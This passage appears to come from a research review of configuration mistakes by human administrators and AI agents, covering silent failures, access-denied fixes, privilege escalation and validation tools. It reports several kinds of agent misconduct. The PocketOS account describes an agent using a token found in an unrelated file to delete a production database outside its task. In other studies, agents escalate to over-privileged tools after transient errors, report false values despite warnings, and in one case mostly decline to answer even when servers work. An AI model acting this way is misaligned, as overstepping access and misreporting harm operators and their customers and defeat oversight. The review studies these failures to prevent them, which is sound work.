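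Even when warned that a result had failed this check, the open models gave wrong answers in 70.1% of runs. Many mentioned the warning and reported the number anyway. When the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count could not be determined, the rate of wrong answers fell to 18.2%. It fell to 1.7% when the program that ran the tools withheld the suspect number, but the agents then mostly gave no answer. Results varied a lot by model. The warning alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly.

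When the GPT-5.6 models ran the check themselves, they gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of the faulty runs. But their accuracy when the server was working fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they refused to answer. An administrator that behaved this way would rarely report success, even when the server was working.

These agents were reading data, not changing settings. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), another study of failing tools, found that 6 to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident, invented answer. Agents usually went wrong by accepting the bad data when they first received it, before retrying anything. If the same is true of configuration work, a check immediately after each change would come when agents usually make the mistake.

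### Reading the value back

An agent can easily make such a check by querying the running server for the value in use. It has to query the server because the file will still show 300. The table shows what this would reveal in the four examples, assuming the server can report its current settings.

| What the operator wrote | What the software did | What reading back shows |
|---|---|---|
| `index_intlen 300` | Used 255 | 255, so the change failed |
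| `yes` for a Squid on/off parameter | Switched it off | Off, so the change failed |
| `commit_siblings = 5`, with `fsync` off | Never used the value | 5, so the change seems to have worked |
| `pending_delete` with no value | Returned every prefix | No stored setting to compare, and the deletions may have begun |

Reading back therefore works for replaced and misread values, but it gives false reassurance about unused ones. Of the 599 silent failures that SPEX provoked, 378 involved a changed value, so this check could have exposed at most about 63% of them. It would have helped the 27 Apache users much less, since 20 of their problems came from one setting disabling or overriding another. To catch such problems, the agent has to test behaviour. For example, the user who wanted to block proxies could have sent a request through one and seen that Apache let it in.

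No experiment on server settings seems to have isolated the effect of reading a value back, but *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) reports a similar result from computer-aided design. Agents built three-dimensional shapes to order. When they worked in a single attempt, they claimed to have finished 153 of 156 times, and 22 of those shapes looked valid but failed a check against the order. When they had to measure the shape before claiming to be done, there were 5 such failures. Measuring a shape can reveal a wrong length just as reading a setting back can reveal a wrong value, and the agents acted on what they found.

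Reading back can also correct the opposite mistake, which is assuming that a change failed when it took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines cases where this happens because the tool reported an error or timed out. An agent that retries without checking may make the change twice. Checking the state before each retry made the agents more reliable, with no change to the model.

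### RIVA and the value of a second check

Reading back fails if the tool used to do it is wrong. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that uses an outdated list of addresses to test whether a machine is reachable. The tool contacts a different device and gets a reply, so the agent concludes that the machine is healthy.

Their system, RIVA, looks for configuration drift, which is a growing difference between a live system and its written specification. One agent decides which property to verify and interprets the results, and a second agent writes and runs the checks. The first agent must have results from $K$ different checks before it reaches a conclusion about a property. RIVA assumes that two different tools are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Sending the same query twice would not provide this protection, and it did not help in the experiment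 by Dip and colleagues.

Abuzakuk and colleagues compared RIVA with an ordinary single agent, both running the open model gpt-oss-120b, on cloud troubleshooting tasks. In some runs, they made either the tool that fetches logs or the one that fetches measurements return nothing without raising an error.

| Agent | All tools working | Log tool returns nothing | Measurement tool returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
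| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check required | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks required | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks required | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a faulty tool, the single agent solved 27.3% of tasks on average, and RIVA with two checks solved 50.0%. This difference is weaker evidence that RIVA resists bad tools than it seems, because the faults hardly affected the single agent. RIVA scored higher with a broken tool than with working ones, perhaps because there was less text to misread. An empty reply is also easier to recognise as a fault than a believable wrong number.

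With working tools, two agents with one required check did no better than a single agent, and the improvement appeared only when a second check was required. This suggests that the division of labour between the agents does not explain most of the improvement, as Abuzakuk and colleagues claim it does. Requiring a third check reduced the score to zero, because the test environment did not offer three different ways to check the same thing and RIVA kept looking until it ran out of steps. A live server may have the same problem if only one command reports a setting.

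### A test with and without reading back

Agents are probably more exposed than people to a false success message if they stop at the message, and less exposed if they read the value back and act on what they find. The share of silent failures they catch would then be

$$c = v\,a$$

where $v$ is the share that reading back makes visible and $a$ is the chance that the agent acts on a mismatch. If $v$ is 0.63, as in the SPEX cases, and $a$ is 0.5, an agent catches about 32% of silent failures. The results with warnings suggest that $a$ varies widely between models.

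An experiment could measure both. Researchers would give agents ordinary server configuration tasks. Half the tasks would contain one of the four kinds of trap, and in the other half the setting would work as written. One group of agents would get only the usual tools and instructions. A second would have to read the value back from the running server after every change. For a third, the program running the tools would compare that value with the intended one and block any report of success if they differed. Human administrators would do the same tasks. The score would be how often the final report was correct about whether the change had taken effect, so an agent that always reported failure would score the same as one that always reported success.

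If the second view is right, reading values back should remove most of the errors from replaced and misread values, but do little for unused settings or for missing values that the software treats as "all". If the agents see 255 after asking for 300 and still report success, they already have the information they need, and only the third group should improve. If the first group does as well as the second, agents already check their work without being told to, though the experiments with false counts give little reason to expect this.

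## What operators do when access is denied

Denied access is harder to overlook than a setting that software silently ignores, because a user who can't open a page complains and an administrator has to change something quickly. The complaint stops whether the administrator grants only the missing access or much more.

Xu and colleagues examined 486 real cases in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), according to Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues in *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2026). Xu and colleagues considered a fix correct only if it allowed the access the user was supposed to have and kept out everyone else. They classed a fix that allowed more as a security misconfiguration, even if it solved the user's problem.

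Shen, Shan and Zhou report in *Multiview* (2023) that administrators introduced such misconfigurations in 38.1% of the cases. For the full sample, that would be about 185 cases. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (2023), the same researchers write that administrators resolved 38.1% of the problems with insecure changes. The two descriptions aren't quite equivalent, since an administrator might open a folder to everybody while experimenting and close it again afterwards.

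The cases came from places such as forums and mailing lists, which underrepresent easy problems, so the share of insecure fixes among all denials is probably lower than 38.1%.

### How a denial leads to a broad grant

Many of the misconfigurations resulted from trial and error, which Xu and colleagues attribute largely to poor feedback from the software. In their study, 87.0% of administrators checked the logs and only 1.6% looked at the source code, whereas Chu assumed that people who adjust obscure settings read the code.

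Logs often don't help operators work out why access was denied. Shen and colleagues studied five server programs and found that, with the usual logging settings, 14.1 to 64.7% of the places where the code refuses access record nothing. Many of the existing messages omit who was refused, what that user tried to do, or which file or table was involved. For example, PostgreSQL may report only that it denied permission for a table, without identifying which of the 12 kinds of privilege the user lacked. The missing details were usually available in the same part of the code, so developers could have included them with little work.

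In one case, a user of the file-transfer server Vsftpd couldn't download a video, and the log showed only "Permission Denied". The administrator first let every account on the machine read, change and run the file, then made the user its owner, then removed the list that restricted who could log in. None of this worked, because the cause was `deny_file`, a setting that blocks files whose names match a pattern. Two of the three changes weakened the server's security and would keep doing so until someone reversed them.

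A broad change that does work is harder to notice. Let $R(c)$ be the set of accesses that configuration $c$ allows, each consisting of a user $s$, an action $a$ and an object $o$. When the user tries again under a new configuration $c'$, the attempt shows only whether

$$(s, a, o) \in R(c')$$

A user who was denied access will succeed on the next attempt after the narrowest fix, but also after a change that gives everyone full access. Suppose a machine has 50 users and 200 files that only their owners can use, and a second user needs to read one file. The narrowest fix adds one permission. A command that opens all the files to everyone lets 49 more users read, change and run each file, which adds 29,400 permissions (49 × 200 × 3). Either change lets the second user read the file, and nobody complains about the 29,399 extra permissions.

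Online advice can make this worse. Shen and colleagues cite a question about denied access in Apache whose most popular answer was to turn off access control completely.

### Searching for the narrowest grant

Multiview, the program that Shen and colleagues built, looks for fixes that grant as little as possible. It works on a virtual copy of the system, where it switches access checks off and on and repeats the refused request until it has found the rules responsible. It then tries three kinds of change: giving the user a different role, allowing more actions on the same object, and adding a rule for a particular file or folder. Suppose two changes, leading to configurations $c_1$ and $c_2$, both let the request through. If

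$$R(c_1) \subset R(c_2)$$

then $c_2$ allows everything that $c_1$ does and more, so Multiview discards it.

Many changes can't be ranked this way. For example, an administrator could add a user to the managers' group, which gives that person access to many files, or open one file to the user's current group, which lets many people access it. Multiview keeps both options and lists the other accesses that each would change. The administrator has to choose because the program has no information about who should have access to which files.

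Shen and colleagues reproduced 112 real cases from eight server programs, and Multiview diagnosed 89 of them, each in under a minute. They then gave five problems based on real cases to 11 professionals and 9 graduate students. Each participant had Multiview's report for two or three problems and could search the web for all of them. A security expert judged whether each fix was safe.

| Problem | Insecure fixes without the report | Insecure fixes with the report |
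|---|---|---|
| The user isn't in the file's Unix group | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The web server can't pass through a folder above the page | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The user isn't in the group that the web server admits | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| A blocklist wrongly includes the user's address | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The access rules misuse a logical operator | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 22 of 50 (44%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |

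Participants also finished 62.0% faster on average with the report. Nobody made an insecure fix on the easiest problem, which supports the guess that the error rate is higher in forum cases than for denials in general.

Participants made the most insecure fixes on a problem in which a student volunteer couldn't open this year's university applications because the server allowed access only to admission officers. Four participants without the report put the volunteer in the officers' group, which can also read financial records. Two let every student see the applications. One participant who had the report also chose the officers' group and ignored the list of what else it would allow.

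In the folder problem, the log message was quite good. It included the name of the page and the cause of the error, which was a missing search permission somewhere along the page's path. Three participants searched the web for the message and copied a command that gave the permission to every user on the machine. The same advice is probably in a language model's training data, so an agent could make the same mistake without searching the web.

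Better messages can still prevent most insecure fixes. Shen and colleagues built a second tool, SecLog, which adds missing details to log messages, and tested it with 32 administrators on six problems. The original messages led to 27 insecure fixes and the improved ones to 1. This is strong experimental support for the view that software design is to blame, because the researchers changed only what the software reported. Multiview's results fit equally well with the view that human limits are to blame, since the program did a search that people rarely have time for. An agent could do much of that search if it looked for a narrow solution before trying a broad one.

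### When an agent's tool fails

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested how often agents use more privilege than a task needs. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete it. Three have limited privileges. The other three go further, for example by using administrator rights, reading unrelated data or skipping an approval step. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the limited tools were sufficient.

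The researchers made calls to the limited tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns, in which it could try again, switch tools or stop. A run counted as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the limited ones.

The study covered eleven models. This table shows six of them, with overall rates calculated from the results for each type of risk.

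| Model | All scenarios | Infrastructure scenarios | Powerful tools had administrator-level rights | Powerful tools affected more users or systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.3% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 46.4% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 37.5% | 42.4% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 17.2% |
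| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 64.3% | 83.5% | 37.4% |

Infrastructure tasks, the closest to system administration, had above-average rates for most models. This group of tasks is small, though, and Claude's 7.1% is probably 4 scenarios out of 56.

The agents that Yang and colleagues tested rarely chose tools that affected more users or systems than necessary, but those that Ji and colleagues tested often exceeded the necessary scope. The difference may come from how the tests present the choice. Yang and colleagues' agents could compare six tool descriptions, while many of Ji and colleagues' agents had to infer from a vague instruction what to change.

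Temporary failures made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a powerful tool. It chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Among runs that were not yet over-privileged, the rate rose from 0.9% to 2.4% and then 6.7%. Of the model's 53 over-privileged runs, 48 followed an error such as a lost connection, which is no evidence that a task needs administrator rights. The scoring is strict, however, because an engineer who had watched two tools fail in a row might also skip the third.

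Instructions to prefer limited tools and to retry before escalating made over-privileged runs less common, but worked less well once tools began to fail. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B refused far more harmful requests, but its rate of over-privileged runs rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is consistent with Kanchi's finding that models more often cite harm than ownership or scope when they hold back. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged tool use worked better, and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

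These errors were not access denials, and Yang and colleagues' agents needed no extra privileges. An administrator facing a denial usually does need to grant some access and must decide how much. The experiment therefore shows that a failure can push an agent towards greater privileges, but not how broadly an agent would change permissions to let a user in.

### The PocketOS deletion

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 had run into a credential mismatch, which it tried to fix by deleting a volume at Railway. Crane, PocketOS's founder, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the agent was able to delete the volume.

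The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on behalf of an account. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier, and Railway's system deleted the production database without asking for confirmation.

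Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane points to a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". At first, Crane could restore only a three-month-old copy. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

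Afterwards the agent wrote to Crane that "you never asked me to delete anything" and quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. The quoted rule covers only Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it did not literally forbid the deletion, though its purpose was obvious.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane's about the token and the request but differs on what Railway's tokens allow. Crane writes that every token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab answers that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or project, and that this one had access to the whole account, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane's complaint is still partly justified, because the narrower tokens limit where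 they work but not which operations they permit. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided.

Abdelwahab also explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway recovered the whole database. Early reports such as Techzine's, which described months of data as not fully recoverable, are therefore out of date. Railway now delays deletions made through the API by 48 hours, as it already did for those made through its dashboard. As in the dispute over Kiro, the two sides agree on most of the events and disagree mainly about which failure to stress.

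The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, though published dates conflict. Crane's own post, written on a Saturday, places it on the previous afternoon, one day after an announcement that Railway made on April 23. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. The OECD's incident monitor, in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), files the case under April 27, which is probably when the incident reached the news. The "30-hour outage" in some reports also seems to be a misreading. Crane had been waiting thirty hours for an answer about recovery, and customers were by then working from the old backup.

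Abdelwahab argues that people know the difference between production and staging even when an API treats them alike, but agents often don't. However, a person had apparently made a similar mistake with the same request eleven days earlier. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer deleted one to resolve the conflict, but it held the production data. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

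The API's lack of a delay made both mistakes worse, as people who blame the software would predict. But blaming the software doesn't explain why the agent was deleting anything. The customer was repairing a database and meant to delete one of its volumes, but picked the wrong one. The agent's task didn't involve deleting a volume, and it used a token that nobody had given it for that task. Its request was a scope violation. If the agent expected to affect only staging, as it wrote, the request was also a scope error.

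### Granting access and finding it

In the human studies, administrators mostly respond to a denial by widening someone's access. They replace configuration $c$ with a broader $c'$, so that $(s, a, o)$ is now allowed. The PocketOS agent left the configuration alone and changed $s$. It acted with the token of a more powerful account $s'$, for which

$$(s', a, o) \in R(c)$$

was already true.

A broad grant may do no damage for months, until an attacker finds it, but anyone who compares the old and new configurations can see it. Borrowed access can do damage in one request, and the same comparison would not reveal it because the configuration is unchanged.

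Part of this contrast comes from what researchers chose to record. Xu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues studied changes to access settings, so they would not have counted borrowing a colleague's password as an insecure fix. People do share passwords and use administrator accounts for convenience. Yang and colleagues gave agents a choice of tools, but the agents did not need to change anyone's permissions. An agent that runs a server could widen a user's access in one task and use a token it finds in the next.

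Of the human tendencies that might carry over to agents, responding to a failure with more power than necessary probably has the best support. A field study and two experiments found it in people, and a test of eleven models found something close to it in agents, whereas the controlled evidence on scope errors covers only agents. The rates cannot be compared, because the human figure of 38.1% and the models' range of 2.6 to 64.9% measure different behaviour in different situations. Newer models may do better, though the PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is from the same generation as the model with the lowest rate in the table.

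A matched study could reuse the five problems from the Multiview experiment, whose materials Shen and colleagues have published. Administrators and agents would work on identical virtual machines, with either the original log messages or improved ones. On half the machines, the researchers would leave a powerful token in an unrelated file. They would then record whether the user got in, whether the person or agent used the token, and how much unnecessary access the fix added:

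$$E = |R(c') \setminus R(c)| - 1$$

The narrowest fix has an $E$ of 0, and the command that opened 200 files to everyone has an $E$ of 29,399. Counting accesses would remove some of the judgement from the scoring, though an expert would still have to decide which accesses matter. The researchers should also record changes that failed but stayed in place, like the two that weakened the Vsftpd server.

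If poor software is the main cause, better messages should reduce $E$ by about as much for agents as for people. If human limits are the main cause, agents should make narrow fixes even with the original messages, because they can test many options before choosing one. If agents fail in a way that people don't, they should use the planted token more often than administrators do, including on problems where their configuration changes are as narrow as an expert's.

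## Configuration validation tools

Validation checks a configuration or a proposed change before it takes effect, whereas counting unnecessary permissions shows how bad a change was after someone has made it. Researchers have been building validation tools for more than twenty years. Most look for settings that break a rule, and they differ mainly in where the rule comes from.

### Comparison with other machines

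If 999 of 1,000 similar machines share a value for a setting, the one different value is suspicious, even if nobody has written a rule about it. PeerPressure, a program from 2004, used this idea. It collected settings from the Windows Registry, where Windows keeps its configuration, on many users' machines and learned which values were normal. Microsoft adopted it for its product support staff, according to *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023). EnCore (2014) also used information about each machine's environment and correlations between settings.

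Finding errors by comparing configurations across machines works badly in data centers, as Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) explain in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*. Operators usually copy one configuration to every machine, so a thousand files contain no more evidence than one, and a mistake that reaches all of them looks normal. Addresses and file paths differ between machines for good reasons, and the comparison can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice. Agents could make this method even less effective, because if many companies let the same model write their settings, its habitual mistakes would become the common values.

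### Latent errors and PCheck

A latent error is a misconfiguration that surfaces only when the software needs a rarely used setting. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a Squid operator set `diskd_program`, the path of a helper program, to a file that didn't exist. Squid uses this path when it rotates its logs, so the server ran normally for days and then hung for more than seven hours. Diagnosis took 48 hours and included two incorrect patches. Reading the value back would not have revealed the error, because Squid would have returned exactly what the operator wrote.

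At a large storage company, latent errors caused 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75.0% of the severe ones. A latent error was about 3.3 times as likely to be severe as any other error. Latent errors also took 31% longer to diagnose on average. Many rarely used settings control backups, error handling or failover (switching to a spare machine), so a mistake in them appears when something else has gone wrong. In Hadoop's file system, for example, a typo in a failover timeout has no effect until the main server fails. The spare can't take over, and the file system becomes unavailable.

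Xu and colleagues examined 182 such parameters in six systems and found 37 in which an error could get past start-up unnoticed. Their tool, PCheck, runs the code that will eventually use a setting while the server is still starting. It works in four steps:

1. It searches the source code for the instructions that use the setting.
2. It works out the other values those instructions need, if the code determines them in advance.
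3. It replaces any instruction that would change the system with a harmless test. Instead of opening a log file, for instance, it asks the operating system whether the program could open it.
4. It runs the result at the end of start-up and reports the setting if an error occurs.

PCheck detected 44 of 58 latent errors (76%). It caught all 20 that involved a wrong type, format or option, 14 of the 19 wrong file paths, and 10 of the other 19. The researchers had found 37 of the 58 errors themselves while designing the tool. The other 21 had caused real failures for users, and PCheck caught 15 of them. Running all the checks added less than a second to start-up.

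Xu and colleagues also ran PCheck on 830 configuration files that people had posted online. It found 282 errors and raised three false alarms. But 188 of the 282 were problems such as a missing folder or an unreachable address on the researchers' own machines, and they note that these settings were probably correct on the machines they came from. The result shows how much a setting's validity depends on the machine, but it doesn't measure how often operators make mistakes.

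PCheck can't detect a value that works but doesn't suit the operator's purpose, such as a memory limit that is valid but too low.

### Running the software's own tests

Large software projects have thousands of tests, which developers usually run with default settings. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) reran these tests with the values an operator was about to deploy, and called each such test a ctest. Some tests work only with one particular value of a parameter, so the researchers' program detects these tests and does not change that parameter in them. The program produced 7,974 ctests for five systems.

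One ctest covers a setting in the database HBase that should lie between 0 and 1. An operator had changed it from 0.1 to 2, and HBase accepted the new value but ran slowly. An existing test of how HBase schedules requests fails with the value 2. Ctests can also expose bugs that appear under valid settings. For example, turning on authorization in Hadoop is valid, but in one version it triggered a fault in the code.

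Sun and colleagues tried the method on 64 real failures, of which 51 were misconfigurations and 13 were bugs of this second kind. Ctests caught 51 of the 64 without any manual work and 62 after the researchers rewrote a few tests. The HBase case shows that the method can catch valid but unintended settings, but 58 of the 62 detections came from the program raising an error. Only three came from a test finding that the software behaved unexpectedly, and the expectations in those tests were the developers', not the operator's.

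When the researchers put deliberate errors into 371 parameters, ctests caught every error for 225 of them and none for 72.

A clean test run can mean several things. Li, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities*, put settings meant to be wrong into six servers and found that 21.3% of the results included neither a failed test nor a log message. In 58.3% of those, the value was actually acceptable. In 20.2% the server had silently corrected it, and in 21.5% the tests never triggered the error. An agent that sees only "all tests passed" can't tell which of these happened.

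### Checking a model of a network

Every router in a network has its own configuration file, and the path traffic takes depends on all of these files. Batfish, a program from 2015, reads the files and works out how the routers would forward traffic. It then checks statements such as "router A can reach every address that begins with 10" or "traffic from B to those addresses passes through C". Because Batfish calculates the behaviour instead of sending sample traffic, a positive result amounts to a proof, provided its model matches the real routers.

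A check like this might have stopped Cloudflare's route leak of January 2026. It would have needed a statement of which addresses the Miami router was allowed to announce to outside networks, and a model that reproduced the router's unusually broad meaning of "internal".

Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, used Batfish to check repairs made by agents. They broke the configurations of realistic networks in 231 ways. On average the faults changed less than 1% of the configuration lines, but up to half of the statements about a network became false as a result. The agents edited a copy of the files, and in some runs they could call the checker at any time.

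| Model | Checker during repair | Fix score | Newly broken statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Both percentages are shares of the same total, the statements that were false before the repair plus those the repair broke. With the checker, both models did less damage to parts of the network that had been working. GPT-5 mini also repaired less, and Asadli and colleagues suggest that checking made it more cautious. Checking may also have used up steps that the model needed for editing, since each agent had a limit of 30 steps and the models tended to use them all.

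The researchers took their statements from the correct version of each network, which an operator repairing a real network wouldn't have. A company could instead take them from last week's working configuration. This would catch accidental damage but also flag every intended change in behaviour until somebody updated the statements.

### Rules for infrastructure plans

Before Terraform changes anything, it can produce a plan that lists each resource it will create, alter or delete. Programs such as Open Policy Agent check the plan against written rules, which might require encryption on every company database or forbid storage that anyone on the internet can read. These programs can also check rules for a single task, for example that the plan contains two servers and a load balancer connected to both.

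*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) used task-specific rules to test whether Terraform files written by language models did what the user had asked. The best method, which drew on structured documentation, produced technically valid files for 75.3% of the 458 tasks, but only 62.6% of tasks had files that were valid and also matched the request. About one in six of the valid files therefore described the wrong infrastructure. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) notes a similar gap in an earlier study, where feedback from failed deployments helped more files deploy, but security and fit with the user's intent lagged far behind.

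Whoever writes the rules and reference answers can also make mistakes. When Nekrasov and colleagues first ran the benchmark's reference solutions, only 59% passed Terraform's planning stage.

### Language models as validators

Ciri, built by Lian and colleagues, uses a language model to check whether a configuration file contains mistakes. The prompt includes the file or the proposed change, a few examples of good and bad settings, and lines of source code that use the parameters. Ciri sends the same prompt several times and keeps the most common answer. It doesn't need settings collected from other machines or a separate program for each kind of server.

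Several groups have used the failures that Sun and colleagues collected, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Tool | Misconfigurations caught, of 51 | Bugs exposed by valid settings, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| ConfMiner, which learns patterns from past configuration files | 27 | Not reported |
| PCheck (the most it could catch, by Sun and colleagues' estimate) | 41 | 0 |
| Ctest, tests converted automatically | 41 | 10 |
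| Ctest, some tests rewritten by hand | 51 | 11 |
| Ciri with Claude 3 Opus | 45 | Not reported |

Ciri took 10 to 70 seconds per file and Ctest took 20 to 230 minutes, so an operator could use Ciri while editing and Ctest before deployment.

Ciri made 45 correct detections and only one incorrect one, but all 51 files contained an error. In a larger test, where half of the files were correct, Claude 3 Opus caught 83% of the wrong parameters, but fewer than half of the parameters it flagged were wrong (a precision of 0.45). An operator who received that many false alarms might well start to ignore the warnings.

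The models were good at finding syntax errors and values outside the allowed range, but poor at finding settings that have no effect because another setting is off. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed errors and false alarms, Claude 3 Opus scored about 0.8 or higher on most kinds of syntax and range error and 0.04 on settings with no effect. In one example, an HBase file set how often to renew login tokens although secure login was off. PostgreSQL's `commit_siblings` also has no effect when `fsync` is off. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do much better. But a model that checks its own change may repeat the misunderstanding that led to it.

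Operators can't easily obtain many of the older tools. Liu and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of misconfiguration troubleshooting and found that only seven had released their tools (the abstract gives six), and that only two of the tools had been updated in recent years. A language model can at least read the configuration of almost any program without anyone adapting the model first.

### Errors that break no rule

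In their SPEX review of past cases, Xu and colleagues give a rough estimate, broken down by system, of how much any of these tools could prevent.

| System | Cases | Avoidable with SPEX | Setting obeyed every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial storage system | 246 | 68 (27.6%) | 76 (30.9%) |
| Apache | 50 | 19 (38.0%) | 9 (18.0%) |
| MySQL | 47 | 14 (29.8%) | 18 (38.3%) |
| OpenLDAP | 49 | 12 (24.5%) | 12 (24.5%) |
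| Total | 392 | 113 (28.8%) | 115 (29.3%) |

Overall, settings that obeyed every rule but didn't do what the user wanted were about as common as the cases SPEX could have helped with. Xu and colleagues give an example of a permission setting that is valid but doesn't let the user open the files. In another 113 cases, the setting broke a rule that SPEX can't infer, usually one that connects two programs. In the last 51, the software had already printed a message naming the faulty parameter.

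A better validator could catch many of those 113, and a test that covers several programs at once might catch mismatches between the programs. But even a validator that enforced every rule would have missed 29% of the cases.

### A smaller share of agents' errors

Agents seem likely to make fewer rule-breaking errors than people, but it is less clear that they will misunderstand their task less often. If only rule-breaking errors become rarer, a validator will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

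Let $r$ be the number of errors that break a rule, $v$ the number of valid but unintended settings, and $d$ the share of rule-breaking errors that the validator detects. The share of all errors it catches is

$$\frac{d\,r}{r+v}$$

Suppose that people make 100 errors in a certain number of changes, and that 70 of those errors break a rule, roughly the share in the SPEX review. In the same number of changes, an agent makes 40 errors, 10 that break a rule and 30 that don't. The validator detects 80% of rule-breaking errors.

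| | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that break a rule | 70 | 10 |
| Valid but unintended settings | 30 | 30 |
| Errors the validator catches | 56 | 8 |
| Share of all errors caught | 56% | 20% |
| Errors that take effect | 44 | 32 |

The agent is the better administrator here because it makes fewer errors that take effect. But alarms fall by 86%, from 56 to 8, while errors that take effect fall by only 27%. A company that judged the agent by the number of alarms would greatly overestimate the improvement. If it then let the agent make twice as many changes, 64 errors would take effect, more than when people made the changes.

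*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) found this pattern in Terraform files written by models. Each of 186 tasks had to pass three checks in order. Terraform checked that the file was valid and then tried to make a plan from it, and Open Policy Agent compared the plan with rules written for that task. The table gives the number of tasks that failed, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

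| Model and method | Failed a technical check | Failed the intent check | Intent share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 151 | 9 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 18 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 28 | 40% |
| GPT-4o with documentation tools | 46 | 9 | 16% |
| GPT-4o with documentation tools and up to three retries | 15 | 14 | 48% |

Jouini calls this "failure promotion", because a file that no longer fails an early check can fail a later one. Among the three models that worked without tools, the strongest, GPT-5.4, had the fewest failures in total but the most at the intent check, which came last, partly because more of its files got that far. The failure rate among files that reached this check was 19% for both GPT-4o (18 of 95) and GPT-5.4 (28 of 144). GPT-5.4 therefore showed no advantage in matching the user's intent once its files were valid, although the extra tasks it got through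 were probably harder.

Retrying with the checkers' error messages removed most of GPT-4o's technical failures. When Jouini also put the text of the task's rules into the prompt, intent failures fell from 14 to 3. Most of the intent failures had come from requirements that the request didn't mention, which even a more capable model can't reliably guess. Giving the model the rules it would be tested on made the task easier, but a company that has written down its requirements can also give them to an agent.

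Most existing validators, like the one assumed in the example, have no rules about the task. Ghorab and colleagues, for instance, counted a repaired Kubernetes file as correct if it had the right format and broke no general rules.

### Comparing a plan with the assignment

Some valid but unintended changes damage resources outside the task. Suppose an agent has to move the staging web server to a larger machine, and it works from a two-week-old copy of the company's Terraform files. Since that copy was made, colleagues have added a database for reports and a store for audit logs. Terraform deletes resources that it manages but that are missing from the files, so the plan would move the server and delete both the database and the audit log store.

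| Planned action | Valid Terraform | Obeys company rules | In the assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge `web-staging` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete `reports-db` | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete `audit-logs` | Yes | Yes | No |

The company's rules require encryption and forbid public access. Deleting a database can't break either rule, because nothing remains that could be unencrypted or public. Whether a deletion is right depends on the ticket, so if the company banned deleting databases altogether, the agent couldn't retire an old one when someone filed a ticket requesting it.

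The missing check compares the plan with the assignment. Let $C$ be the set of actions in the plan, each made up of an operation and a resource, and let $D$ be the set of assigned actions, as in Kanchi's definition of a violation. The actions that nobody asked for are

$$U = C \setminus D$$

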